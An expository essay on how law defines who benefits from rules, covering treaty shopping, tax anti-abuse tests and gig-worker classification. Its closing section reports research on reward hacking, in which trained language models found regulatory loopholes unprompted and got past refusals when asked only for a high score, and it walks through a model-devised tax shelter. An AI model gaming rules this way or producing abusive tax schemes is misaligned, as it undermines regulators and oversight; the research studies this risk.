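Fixed tests also exclude some companies that nobody set up to avoid tax. If a family in Country B sells 60 percent of its investment company to foreigners, the company fails the ownership test and may have no active business that would qualify it instead. American treaties usually let the tax authority grant the benefit anyway if the company shows that obtaining it was not one of the principal purposes of its structure. This purposive standard can bring a company back into the class, much as a hardship clause might have done for Dutch parents.

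An LOB can also miss a conduit, because a company that qualifies can let an outsider use its treaty benefits. An outsider could lend $100 million to a listed company in Country B, which lends the money to a borrower in Country A, receives the interest taxed at the treaty rate, and passes it on to the outsider minus a small margin. The listed company passes the LOB test, so the treaty needs another rule to deny the treaty rate on that interest.

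The choice of which fact to test matters as much here as in residence tests for people. When India and Mauritius revised their treaty in 2016, they offered a reduced tax rate on some share sales for two years and denied it to "shell" companies. A company counted as a shell if it had spent less than 2.7 million rupees, then about $40,000, on its operations in Mauritius in the previous twelve months. An investor with millions at stake would readily spend that much to qualify. The negotiators may have foreseen this, because they also denied the rate to any company whose affairs were arranged primarily to obtain it.

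### The principal purpose test

The principal purpose test, or PPT, is a short anti-avoidance rule that countries write into the treaty itself. A tax authority applies it in two steps:

1. Is it reasonable to conclude that obtaining the treaty benefit was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement?
2. If so, would granting the benefit still accord with the object and purpose of the treaty provisions involved?

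The taxpayer loses the benefit if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. The tax authority only has to reach a reasonable conclusion about the taxpayer's purpose, and in practice the taxpayer then has to show that the exception applies.

The exception protects investors who take a treaty into account when they make a real investment. The OECD gives the example of an electronics manufacturer that wants to build a factory abroad and finds three equally suitable countries. It picks the only one that has a treaty with its home country. The manufacturer keeps the benefit, because it mainly wants to expand its business and treaties exist partly to encourage such investment.

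A bare conduit fails because its only purpose is the lower rate. An investment fund is harder to judge if it pools money from twenty countries and settles in Country B for the courts, experienced accountants and treaties. These can all be genuine reasons, but a commercial reason doesn't save the fund if the treaty rate was also a principal purpose. The fund would then have to rely on the exception.

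The likely results for different versions of the conduit are:

| Company in Country B | Beneficial owner | Limitation on benefits | Principal purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell that must pass the dividend on at once | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shell that is free to keep the dividend, and does | May pass | Fails | Probably fails |
| The same company with an office and staff who manage investments | Probably passes | Fails | Uncertain |
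| Foreign-owned factory that receives dividends from its own sales company | Passes | Passes through its active business | Passes |
| Listed company that lends on an outsider's money | Fails | Passes, unless another rule catches the payment | Probably fails |

The limitation-on-benefits (LOB) rule produces the most certain results, but its result for the listed company is wrong. The principal purpose test (PPT) can catch all the abusive versions, but its result is uncertain for the company with an office and staff, which is the version a well-advised investor would probably build.

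### The minimum standard

In 2015 governments working through the OECD agreed that every participating country should protect its treaties against treaty shopping. They could not agree on one method. Mosquera Valderrama (2019), in *What Does the PPT Say about Global Tax Governance?*, sets out the permitted combinations:

- a PPT alone;
- a PPT with a simplified or detailed LOB;
- a detailed LOB with rules against conduit financing.

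A detailed LOB needs the extra rules because of cases like the listed company above. An official review in March 2019 found that countries were choosing the options with a PPT. This is understandable, since a PPT is one paragraph that fits any treaty, while a detailed LOB runs to several pages that the two countries must negotiate.

Amending thousands of treaties one by one would have taken decades, so the OECD drafted a multilateral instrument, a single treaty that changes many others. According to *The Multilateral Instrument*, a report on a University of Michigan conference, 71 jurisdictions signed the treaty on June 7, 2017. It came into force for the first five in July 2018 (Korving and van Hulten, *MLI*).

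The United States did not sign. It already had detailed LOBs in most of its treaties and domestic rules on conduit financing. It had also resisted purpose tests before. In 1999 the Senate approved new treaties with Italy and Slovenia only on condition that they drop a "main purpose" test, which its foreign relations committee considered vague and subjective. American companies also claim treaty benefits worldwide, and a vague test would give foreign tax offices discretion over those claims.

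A detailed rule also suits this tax because the company paying the dividend must decide on the day of payment how much to withhold, and it may owe the difference if it withholds too little. In the Danish case the subsidiary was liable because it knew why the group had placed Y Cyprus in the chain. A company paying an unrelated shareholder can ask for an ownership certificate, but it can't readily investigate the shareholder's motives. Kaplow's arithmetic also supports a detailed rule, since companies in a large economy make many such payments every year.

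### Alta Energy: an exemption left open

Canada's treaty with Luxembourg had none of these three defenses for the income at stake in *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg S.A.R.L.* (2021), a Supreme Court of Canada case. The New York private equity firm Blackstone and a Texas oil company had founded an American company that invested almost $300 million in Alberta shale land through a Canadian subsidiary. Their advisers warned that Canada would tax the gain when they sold, as its treaty with the United States allowed. The Luxembourg treaty exempted gains on shares in a company whose value came mainly from land it used in its business. In 2012 the investors therefore moved the subsidiary under a new Luxembourg company, which had no business in Luxembourg and held no other investment. The Luxembourg company sold the subsidiary's shares to Chevron the next year for about $680 million, at a gain of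 more than $380 million, and the money went straight to the partnership that owned the Luxembourg company.

The government conceded that the company was a resident of Luxembourg, and the company conceded that it had set up the deal for tax reasons. The only remaining question under Canada's general anti-avoidance rule was whether the deal abused the treaty. The court decided by six votes to three that it did not.

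Justice Côté's reasons for the majority rested largely on what the two countries had left out:

- When they signed the treaty in 1999, the OECD's commentary already offered a range of clauses against conduits, and they adopted hardly any of them.
- They excluded certain tax-exempt Luxembourg holding companies by name, but no other companies with weak ties to the country.
- They reserved the relief on dividends, interest and royalties for beneficial owners, but did not do this for capital gains.
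- Around the same time Canada put purpose tests into its treaties with Nigeria, Ukraine, Peru and others.

Côté concluded that Canada had knowingly left the exemption "unguarded" to attract foreign investment. On this view, the government had come to regret the bargain and was asking the court to rewrite it.

Justices Rowe and Martin dissented, arguing that the treaty gives the right to tax to the country with the closest economic connection to the income, and that Luxembourg had no real connection to this gain. They thought Parliament was entitled to rely on its general rule instead of negotiating a specific clause for every abuse. Rowe's approach prevailed two years later in *Deans Knight*, where the government had better evidence of purpose and didn't have to show what a second country had intended.

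In both the Danish and Canadian cases, the drafters had protected one route with a beneficial-ownership requirement and left another without it. The European court filled the gap with a general principle, while the Canadian court treated the gap as deliberate. Drafters who add a safeguard to only some routes therefore risk a court treating the others as open. They could reduce that risk by stating that specific exclusions do not limit the general rule.

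Côté thought that a purpose test like those in Canada's other treaties would most likely have caught the Luxembourg company. The PPT might be less certain to catch it, because of its exception. If the exemption exists only to attract investment, a company that brings in $300 million arguably fulfills that purpose, whoever owns it. The multilateral instrument makes that argument harder by adding a preamble stating that the countries do not intend their treaty to create opportunities for treaty shopping. Osler's *Supreme Court releases Alta Energy decision* (2021) said that the PPT's effect on such cases remained to be seen.

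A government can also misjudge what it will gain from such a bargain. Beer and Loeprick studied 41 African economies from 1985 to 2015 and found that treaties with investment hubs tended to reduce tax revenue and were not associated with additional investment. Canada's position differs from that of most African countries, but the finding is a reason to doubt that an unguarded exemption pays for itself.

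### Tiger Global: old promises and new tests

India's Supreme Court took a much stricter view in January 2026. In 2018, three Mauritius companies belonging to the American investment firm Tiger Global had sold Walmart shares in Flipkart, an online retailer whose Singapore parent company drew much of its value from India. For decades, Mauritius residents had paid no Indian tax on gains from shares, and when the two countries ended that exemption, they preserved it for shares bought before April 2017. The companies also held certificates of residence from Mauritius.

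They asked India's Authority for Advance Rulings, a body that told investors in advance what tax they would owe, to confirm the exemption. The authority was barred from considering transactions that appeared at first sight to be designed to avoid tax, and it rejected their application on that ground. The Delhi High Court sided with the companies in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *India Top Court Says Tiger Global Liable for Flipkart Taxes* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court overturned that ruling and held the gains taxable.

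The Supreme Court Observer's case page, *Taxability of Share Sale under India–Mauritius DTAA*, states the holding more narrowly. The authority may reject such an application at the outset, and a residence certificate does not prevent it from looking for abuse. The page adds that the court accepted the authority's preliminary finding that the Mauritius companies were conduits. The court also held that the treaty exemption covered only direct sales of Indian shares, and Tiger Global had sold shares in Flipkart's Singapore parent. So Tiger Global lost partly on an ordinary reading of the text, which required no test of purpose.

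Commentators disagree about the role of India's general anti-avoidance rule. IBFD's *Tiger Global Not Exempt from Taxation for Sale of Shares in Flipkart* (2026) reports a finding that the companies had carried out an impermissible arrangement under that rule. A commentary on Mondaq suggests that the judgment strengthens similar principles even where the rule does not expressly apply. The LawStreet Journal (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the rule can reach a gain that arises after it came into force, however old the investment is.

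Investors have some reason to feel misled. In 2003 the same court had upheld the use of Mauritius companies and the official practice of accepting their residence certificates. The court distinguished that ruling because it came before India had a statutory anti-avoidance rule. The distinction is fair, but many investors had understood the protection of old shares as a promise that the new rules would not affect those shares. DLA Piper (2026) says the decision unsettles several long-standing principles, and notes that a Delhi tax tribunal applied it about two weeks later to a solar company based in Singapore. EY (2026) says investors must now show commercial substance and real decision-making to get treaty benefits.

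Verdictum's *India Must Preserve Tax Sovereignty While Entering International Treaties* reports that the Indian court also proposed that future treaties include their own safeguards, such as denying benefits in cases of treaty shopping. Côté would presumably approve, since an express clause makes it harder to argue that a country chose to tolerate conduits.

The conduits in all these cases had little substance, and the results depended heavily on who had to prove what. Canada's government had to show clear abuse, and the company got the benefit of any doubt. The Danish authority had to prove that the recipient was a conduit but did not have to identify the real owner. In India a preliminary finding was enough to turn the companies away. A country can therefore make a purposive test stricter or looser by changing what each side must prove, without changing its definition of abuse.

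### Has treaty shopping declined?

On the day of the signing ceremony in 2017, the OECD's Pascal Saint-Amans said that "treaty shopping will be killed" (Tax Justice Network, 2017). *Multilateral tax treaty revision to combat tax avoidance* (Hohmann, Merlo and Riedel, 2025) found that treaty shopping had not significantly dropped since then, and rejected the claim that the new rules had killed it.

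Hohmann writes in a post for ICTD, a research center on taxation in lower-income countries, that investment passing through conduit countries "declined moderately at best". This result held up when the researchers analyzed the data in several ways, so the findings are consistent with a moderate fall but not a collapse. The evidence covers only the first few years of the new rules, before most courts could apply them, and a few large defeats like Tiger Global's could still change what investors do.

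Part of the explanation is that the instrument doesn't cover every treaty. It changes a treaty only if both countries sign and ratify the instrument and both list that treaty. Many countries left some treaties off their lists, and countries with weaker tax administrations were less likely to use the instrument at all. Hohmann suggests that enforcing the new provisions would take their officials away from other work. Countries adopted the optional clauses even less often. By June 2021, only 29 had chosen an extra rule against routing income through branches in third countries, and it changed only 141 treaties.

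The conduit countries all signed the instrument early and listed most of their treaties under it, although they profit from treaty shopping. Hohmann and her co-authors' explanation is that a company can escape the new rules by doing more real business in the conduit country, so stricter rules bring that country offices and jobs. They find indications that firms have expanded their activity there.

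This is a poor result for Country A, as the opening example shows. Suppose the investor responds to the PPT by spending $3 million a year on an office and staff in Country B. If that satisfies the test, the investor still gains $17 million on a $100 million dividend, Country B gains the $3 million, and Country A still loses $20 million in tax. Owners with dividends below $15 million would save less tax than the $3 million cost, so the stricter rule mainly removes the smaller outsiders.

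Someone who moves to a country to meet a residence test really joins the class of beneficiaries, but an investor who hires ten people in Luxembourg still lives somewhere else. For companies, the amount of local activity is therefore a weak sign of membership, because outsiders can buy as much of it as a court seems to require. An ownership test is harder for outsiders to meet, since they would have to hand half the company to people who belong to the class. That is a reason to expect a limitation-on-benefits rule to hold up better against large investors, although the studies of the multilateral instrument can't confirm it, because so few countries chose to rely on such a rule without a principal purpose test.

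## Employment law: courts that read "worker" by its purpose

Treaty shoppers try to get into a beneficiary class, whereas in employment law the incentive is mostly to keep people out, because employers save money when the people who work for them fall outside the class. Employers also write the contracts, so they can call these people independent contractors. British judges have responded with a method from tax cases. California and the European Union have instead changed what each side must prove about a worker's status.

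### Uber's paperwork

In 2016 about 40,000 people drove for Uber in the UK. Two of them, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, brought a test case for the minimum wage and paid leave. The UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021) sets out how Uber had arranged the contracts:

- Drivers signed an agreement with Uber BV, the Dutch company that owns the app. It described the driver as an independent business that bought software services from Uber BV and sold rides to passengers.
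- Passengers accepted terms under which Uber London, the licensed local operator, took bookings only as the driver's agent.
- Drivers and Uber London had no written contract with each other.

On paper, the passenger hired the driver, and Uber collected the fare on the driver's behalf and kept a fee, which was 20 percent for Aslam and Farrar. The app produced an invoice from the driver to the passenger but never sent the passenger a copy.

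British law gives the rights in question to "workers", a wider class than employees. It includes anyone who has a contract, written or not, to do work personally for another party, unless that party is a client or customer of their own business. Nobody doubted that the drivers did the driving themselves, so the dispute was about whether they did it for Uber London or for the passengers.

Uber wanted the judges to start from the written agreements. In 2011 the same court had disregarded car cleaners' contracts that allowed them to send substitutes, although everyone expected them to turn up in person. Uber argued that, under that ruling, a tribunal could ignore a written term only if it contradicted what really happened, and that its own contracts matched its practice. One of the three Court of Appeal judges agreed.

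### A tax method applied to people

All six Supreme Court judges ruled for the drivers. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, began with a narrow flaw in Uber's case. Only Uber London could lawfully accept bookings in London, and no driver had authorized it to act as their agent. Uber's lawyers might have fixed that flaw with one more document, so it matters that Leggatt went on to the general question.

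He reasoned that the drivers' rights came from statutes, so the court had to work out whom Parliament meant by "worker", whatever the parties had signed. He cited two tax rulings that followed Ramsay, one from the UK and one from Hong Kong, for the method of reading a provision by its purpose and viewing the facts realistically. Parliament's purpose was to protect people who depend on someone else for their work and have little say over pay and conditions. If the written contract were the starting point, the company that drafted it could decide whether the law applied.

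Uber had relied on a value-added tax case in which the court started from the contracts and accepted that a hotel-booking website was only an agent. Leggatt replied that businesses are generally free to choose their structure for that tax, short of abuse, while employment law exists partly because one side dictates the contract. The hotels also set their own prices and competed for guests. Judges who interpret statutes by their purpose can therefore give the same kind of document a lot of weight under one and very little under another.

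The tribunal's findings about control then decided the case. Leggatt emphasized five:

- Uber set the fares. Drivers could charge less, at their own expense, but not more.
- Uber dictated the terms of the contract.
- Drivers learned the destination only at the pickup. Those who accepted too few requests got warnings and then a ten-minute lockout, which an internal Uber document called a "penalty".
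- Uber vetted the cars and directed the route, and it could remove a driver whose average rating stayed below 4.4. Passengers could not use the ratings to choose a driver.
- Uber kept drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details, so no driver could build up regular customers.

In practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer hours. They chose when to work, but Leggatt held that someone can be a worker while working even if they have no obligations between periods of work.

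### Rights that nobody can sign away

The employment statutes also void any agreement that excludes or limits their protection. Uber's contract had drivers acknowledge that Uber did not direct or control them. Under ordinary English contract law, people can bind themselves to such a statement even if they know it is untrue, so the clause would have stopped a driver from proving the opposite in court. Leggatt treated it as equivalent to a promise not to claim the minimum wage, and held it void.

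Even under a good definition, someone who needs money today may well sign away a future entitlement for a small payment, or because a company demands it as a condition of service. A ban on contracting out is easy to draft and removes the payer's reason to ask for such a waiver.

But a ban like this only cancels contract wording, and a company can change the facts instead. In 2017, shortly before a hearing on union recognition for its London riders, the delivery company Deliveroo gave them a new contract with an almost unlimited right to send a substitute. Unlike the car cleaners' clause, this one was real. A few riders used it, and Deliveroo let them, since granting the right was little burden to the company. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of the human right to form and join unions, largely because they did not have to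 do the work personally.

The law firm Blake Morgan's *Supreme Court rules Uber drivers are workers* points out that each case turns on its own facts, so the Uber judgment might give other companies little guidance. The academic article *The future of employment* welcomes the purposive approach but accepts that it leaves important questions unanswered. The approach is also slow, with more than four years passing between the tribunal's hearing in the Uber case and the final judgment. Computer Weekly's *Uber driver Yaseen Aslam on his Supreme Court battle* describes how Aslam had to prove in court that he was a worker before he could use the protection for whistleblowers.

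### The ABC test

California puts that burden on the company. In a 2018 case about parcel drivers, *Dynamex*, the state's supreme court adopted the "ABC test" for its wage rules, and in 2019 the legislature extended it to other employment laws in a statute known as AB5. The law presumes that a person who works for a company is its employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- (A) The person is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
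- (B) The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- (C) The person customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

The court illustrated part B with a shop that hires a plumber to fix a leak. The plumber can be a contractor because the shop doesn't sell plumbing. A clothing manufacturer can't treat the people it pays to sew dresses at home as contractors, because making clothes is its business.

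Part B is probably the strongest part of the test, because it depends on what business a company is in, which is hard to change. An app company can loosen its control over workers with a software update. In 2020, with AB5 in force, Uber began showing Californian drivers the destination in advance and let them set a multiple of the standard fare. It withdrew the fare-setting and restricted the destination information in 2021, after voters exempted it from the test. Uber could not so easily stop selling rides. It argued that it was a technology company, not a transport company, but in August 2020 a San Francisco judge rejected this and ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as contractors.

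The test also covered people few legislators had in mind. Freelance writers often work in the usual course of a publisher's business, and AB5 at first exempted them only up to 35 pieces a year for each publication. Vox Media responded by ending its arrangements with about 200 freelancers in California. Legislators removed the cap in 2020 and added many other exemptions. Because the test left no room for judgment, each hard case went back to the legislature, where organized professions did well at winning exemptions.

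### Proposition 22

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent about $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a ballot measure to make app-based drivers independent contractors. They also threatened to suspend or cut back service if they had to employ the drivers. The measure passed in November 2020 with about 59 percent of the vote.

Under the measure, a driver is a contractor if the company does not set their hours, require them to accept any particular request, or stop them from working elsewhere. The companies already came close to meeting these conditions. None of the conditions concerns control over prices, which Leggatt treated as of major importance three months later. In return, drivers got a minimum rate for time spent on trips, accident insurance and, if they worked enough hours, money toward health insurance.

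The campaign was cheap for the companies compared with employing their drivers. Analysts at Barclays had estimated that it would cost Uber about $500 million a year to employ its Californian drivers. Uber spent nearly $60 million on the campaign, about six weeks' worth of that cost.

A union and several drivers challenged Proposition 22. They argued that voters could not remove drivers from workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work, by ballot measure, because the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over that system. A trial judge agreed in 2021 and struck down the whole measure. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in 2023, and in July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure because voters share the legislature's power to make law.

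The measure would be hard to repeal. The legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote in each house, and only in ways consistent with its purpose. But the appeals court had struck down a clause that treated any law on collective bargaining by drivers as an amendment, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers form unions while they remain contractors.

### Europe's presumption of employment

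The EU's Platform Work Directive gave the 27 member states until December 2, 2026 to write a presumption of employment into national law. The presumption applies where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, according to Philipp Dunkel's blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026). The platform must then prove that the person is self-employed.

Under the original 2021 proposal, two out of five signs of control, such as setting pay or restricting contact with customers, would have triggered the presumption. Governments couldn't agree on the list, and the final text leaves each country to decide which facts count under its own law. A rider may therefore have to show a good deal of control before the presumption applies, whereas California's applies from the start.

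A presumption is easy to overrate. British minimum-wage law has contained one since 1998, yet Leggatt said that the Uber case did not depend on the burden of proof, because the parties mainly disagreed about what the known facts amounted to. Presumptions help most when the payer holds the evidence. The directive may therefore be more useful, because it also requires platforms to explain their automated systems and lets workers obtain human review of important decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

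Most EU countries missed the deadline. On December 1, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws and that about half of the other 24 countries were still debating theirs. Two days later, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, counted four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists with the other three. Stawiska adds that unions expect some of the remaining countries to weaken their existing labor laws.

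The European Commission can take countries to court for missing the deadline to write a directive into national law. Until a country does so, riders there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. No government voted against this directive in 2024, and only Germany abstained. Thoughts of a European describes the delay as a form of veto.

Germany also shows how a platform can accept a presumption of employment and still avoid an employer's obligations. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses food-delivery platforms there that get their riders through subcontractors. A rider may already be employed by the subcontractor, a small firm, in which case the presumption adds nothing. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has asked for a law requiring platforms to employ riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracting,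 which would add a fixed rule about who must pay to the flexible test of who counts as an employee.

### A federal test that changes with the president

For the US federal minimum wage and overtime, officials and courts ask whether someone depends economically on a company for work or is really in business for themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor announced a new version of that test on November 19 in *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026). The new rule replaces the Biden administration's 2024 rule and is much like the first Trump administration's 2021 rule. US federal law has no ABC test, but the new rule leaves state laws such as California's in place.

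The new rule takes effect on January 22, 2027. WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026) summarizes the law firm Michael Best's analysis that two "core" factors, the company's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, usually outweigh the rest. Actual practice still counts for more than contract wording. App drivers would be hard to classify. They choose their own schedules and can work for rivals, which points toward their being contractors, but they can earn more only by working longer, the fact Leggatt stressed, which points toward their being employees.

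The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, welcomed the rule as clearer for companies and for people who want to work for themselves. The law firm Michael Best expects such rules to keep changing with each administration, so any clarity may be temporary. Courts may also give such rules less weight than before, because, as the law firm Duane Morris notes, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

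### Does a strong definition only move the fight?

California fits that account best. The companies lost under the ABC test and then paid for a campaign that won them an exemption. When a definition is hard to avoid, companies have more reason to try to change the law, and a few large companies can share the cost of a campaign more easily than hundreds of thousands of drivers can.

But AB5 still changed the outcome. Proposition 22 gave drivers guarantees they had lacked before, presumably because the companies needed something to offer voters. The ABC test also still covers many Californians outside the app companies, including truck owners, who spent years trying to get out of it in court and failed. In Britain, Parliament left the definition of "worker" alone after the Uber judgment, and Uber changed its practice within a month. British companies had no ballot measure to turn to, and minimum-wage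 status was a smaller burden than full employment would have been.

Strong wording seems to improve beneficiaries' bargaining position, even when it doesn't decide the outcome. How long the gain lasts depends on how easily payers can get the law changed. A legislature could make exemptions as hard to pass as Proposition 22 made its own repeal, but that rule would also have kept AB5's mistake about freelance writers in place.

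### What happened to pay, hours and jobs

In March 2021 Uber announced that more than 70,000 British drivers would get holiday pay, a pension and at least the minimum wage, but it applied the minimum wage only from when a driver accepted a trip. The UK Supreme Court had upheld an employment tribunal's finding that working time also included waiting, if the driver was logged in, in the licensed area and ready to accept trips. At the 2021 rate of £8.91 an hour, a driver who was logged in for 40 hours and on trips for 25 of them was guaranteed £223 under Uber's interpretation and £356 under the tribunal's. Uber had some basis for its position, because the findings dated from 2016 and the answer might differ for a driver who was also logged in to a rival's app. Even so, Uber had accepted that its drivers were workers and then reduced what it owed them by counting fewer of their hours.

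A wage floor also doesn't protect earnings above it. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford (2025) studied about 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who had obtained their own data. After Uber introduced more variable pricing in 2023, their average hourly pay, before costs and adjusted for inflation, fell from about £22 to £19. The drivers were volunteers and may not be typical, and nothing in the study suggests that worker status caused the fall.

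Waiting time also matters in California, where Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage for time on trips, plus an amount per trip mile that began at 30 cents. Suppose a driver spends 40 minutes of an hour on trips and covers 20 miles, 13 of them on trips. With the 2021 state minimum wage of $14, the guarantee comes to $11.20 for time and $3.90 for mileage. If the car costs 40 cents a mile to run, the driver keeps $7.10, about half the ordinary minimum wage. Many drivers earn more than the guarantee, and the companies object to counting waiting time because a driver may spend it working for someone else.

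Companies argue that employment would take away drivers' flexibility and, for many, their work. Uber predicted in 2020 that it would have about three-quarters fewer drivers in California if it had to employ them. Uber had an interest in that forecast, and Proposition 22 prevented anyone from testing it. Drivers do benefit from flexibility. Keith Chen and colleagues, some of whom had worked for Uber, estimated in 2019 that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have under less flexible arrangements.

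The Uber judgment didn't require fixed hours, but a company that must pay for waiting has a reason to limit how many people wait. After New York City set a pay floor that took idle time into account, Uber and Lyft at times locked drivers out of their apps. If the company pays only for trips, higher pay attracts more drivers and each gets fewer trips. Seattle set a minimum payment for each delivery in 2024, and Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found that established couriers then completed fewer deliveries and spent more time idle, so their monthly earnings hardly changed. Neither city reclassified anyone, but reclassification would bring the same choice between limiting how many people can work and letting the benefit to each of them shrink.

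The best evidence on how AB5 itself affected jobs comes from other occupations. A 2024 study from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found that in the affected occupations self-employment fell by about 10 percent and overall employment by about 4 percent, with no clear rise in ordinary jobs. These estimates are hard to trust fully because AB5 took effect weeks before the pandemic, but they give some reason to doubt that companies simply hired their former contractors as employees.

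Spain has presumed delivery riders to be employees since 2021. Deliveroo left the country that year. Its rival Glovo kept using self-employed riders despite large fines, and did not announce until December 2024 that it would hire them.

A company can also replace its workers with machines, and even the best definition of "worker" protects only people who still have paid work. Uber already sells rides in Waymo's driverless cars in some American cities, and those cars have no driver to whom any of these laws could apply.

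## AI systems as loophole finders and as judges

Researchers have begun to give AI systems the kind of work that lawyers charged for when they wrote Uber's contracts and Matco's agreement with Forbes. They have also tested whether AI systems can tell a loophole from a legitimate plan, which matters if courts or tax offices ever use these systems to apply purposive standards.

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system grades a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Models often learn to raise the score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, point out that a regulation resembles a scoring system. It sets measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and often states its purpose only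 in part. They asked whether a model trained to do well under a regulation would find loopholes without being asked to.

### Rediscovering old loopholes

The team built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two copy real rules with known loopholes, on subjects such as the Texas two-step, share sales by company insiders and airline tickets. The researchers removed the patches regulators later added and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 put the same loopholes in fantasy worlds, where a model can't recognize them from the news.

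Each round of the experiment works like this:

1. The model reads the rule, the scoring system and any patches so far, and writes six plans. The prompt asks for a high score and doesn't mention loopholes.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out what actions each plan involves, what would follow from them, and how many points the plan earns. The first model can't see the assumptions behind this step.
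3. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. The others get more the better they do, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. Training adjusts the first model toward the plans that earned more.
5. The system writes a new patch against each successful exploit.

After ten rounds, the model has written 60 plans. The researchers compared this with three ways of getting 60 plans out of the same model without training it. The figures are the share of patches in the answer key that at least one plan would have made necessary:

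| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fantasy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reward | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| One batch of plans, no feedback | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search (combining and altering the best plans) | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Training beat asking the model 60 times by only seven points on the real rules, and it ranked second to last in the fantasy worlds. The model seems to have had most of the ability already. That is arguably more worrying for drafters than the main result, because anyone can ask a model 60 times.

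The model may have read about the real loopholes, all of which were public. Memory should have helped much less in the fantasy worlds, but every method still found at least half of the loopholes there.

The scoring is somewhat generous. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten later amendments. It suggested booking a connecting flight and getting off at the stopover, which can be cheaper than flying there directly. It also suggested taking only hand luggage, so that no checked bags would go on to the final destination. The plan is a single paragraph of general tips, and some of its nine matches rest on a few words. Liu and colleagues accept that their AI grader may give too much credit to broad plans, though human annotators agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled matches.

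### What penalties and patches did

The researchers also multiplied the points a plan lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the same ones. The deterrence formula for tax shelters could explain this, since a plan that stays within the wording of the rules may seldom incur a penalty, however large.

The team continued for 100 rounds in five of the real rule systems. The model found 64 distinct loopholes in the drug-patent rules and 65 in the airline rules, and the system wrote more than 50 patches for each. The basketball salary cap held up best, with 12 loopholes and 12 patches. Later plans often kept the original exploit and changed the description to fit the latest patch, because many patches banned a visible feature of the plan and left the underlying mechanism intact. Under the invented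 AI law, a patch that barred companies from splitting in two would have the same weakness, since a company could split in three. Canada's drafters wrote a similar rule when they set a threshold at 75 percent of a company's share value.

Dozens of patches did, however, make the exploits much less profitable. Scores peaked early and then declined in four of the five systems. By the last round, none of the model's plans in four of the systems passed the simulation's checks. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many honest plans the patches would also have blocked, which is the usual drawback of a long rulebook.

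Safeguards inside the model did little. Models often refused when the researchers told them outright to hack the system, but almost never when the researchers asked for a high score instead, although the resulting plans exploited the same kinds of gaps. Making the model's output less varied reduced its success rate on three of the systems from 70 to 57 percent, and other changes to the training had less effect.

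The paper describes several limits. The simulation simplifies how people exploit and close loopholes, so it provides evidence of a mechanism but doesn't estimate real losses. The answer key contains only loopholes that regulators had noticed. The team did not test institutional defenses, such as expert review or monitoring after a law takes effect. It also used small and mid-sized models that anyone can download. Four other models, including some from 2026, rediscovered 46 to 52 percent of the patches. The strongest models available now would probably find more.

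### A new tax shelter

SocioHack's rules fit on a page or two. Real tax law is much harder to search, and Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested models on it in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* They reconstructed 36 known American tax strategies, 29 of them from the tax authority's public list of transactions that taxpayers must report. Public accounts leave out the details a taxpayer would need, so each strategy took a tax expert at least nine hours to work out and check.

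In one test, the researchers removed one step from a strategy and asked models to supply it. The best models of 2025 gave an equivalent step slightly more than half the time. In a harder test, two models from 2024 had to devise the whole strategy from only the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. The expert judged 11 of 36 attempts by OpenAI's o1-preview workable, and 7 of 36 by Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

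One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which a bank pools several customers' money, and two offsetting contracts like those in Harbor's shelter. Suppose that a taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund and the contracts move by $10 million:

1. The fund sells the losing contract. The taxpayer's share of the loss is $9 million.
2. The other investors put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share of the fund to 10 percent.
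3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning contract. The taxpayer's share of the gain is $1 million.

The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer reports a net loss of $8 million. Congress had written a rule against paired contracts like these, but the strategy avoids it by selling both within one tax year.

TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* quotes the strategy's discoverers, who call it "probably a loser in court" and say taxpayers would likely have to report it. They had given it the top grade because it worked under the legal texts in the prompt. But a judge could also apply a doctrine such as economic substance, and would presumably ask whether the taxpayer had really lost anything.

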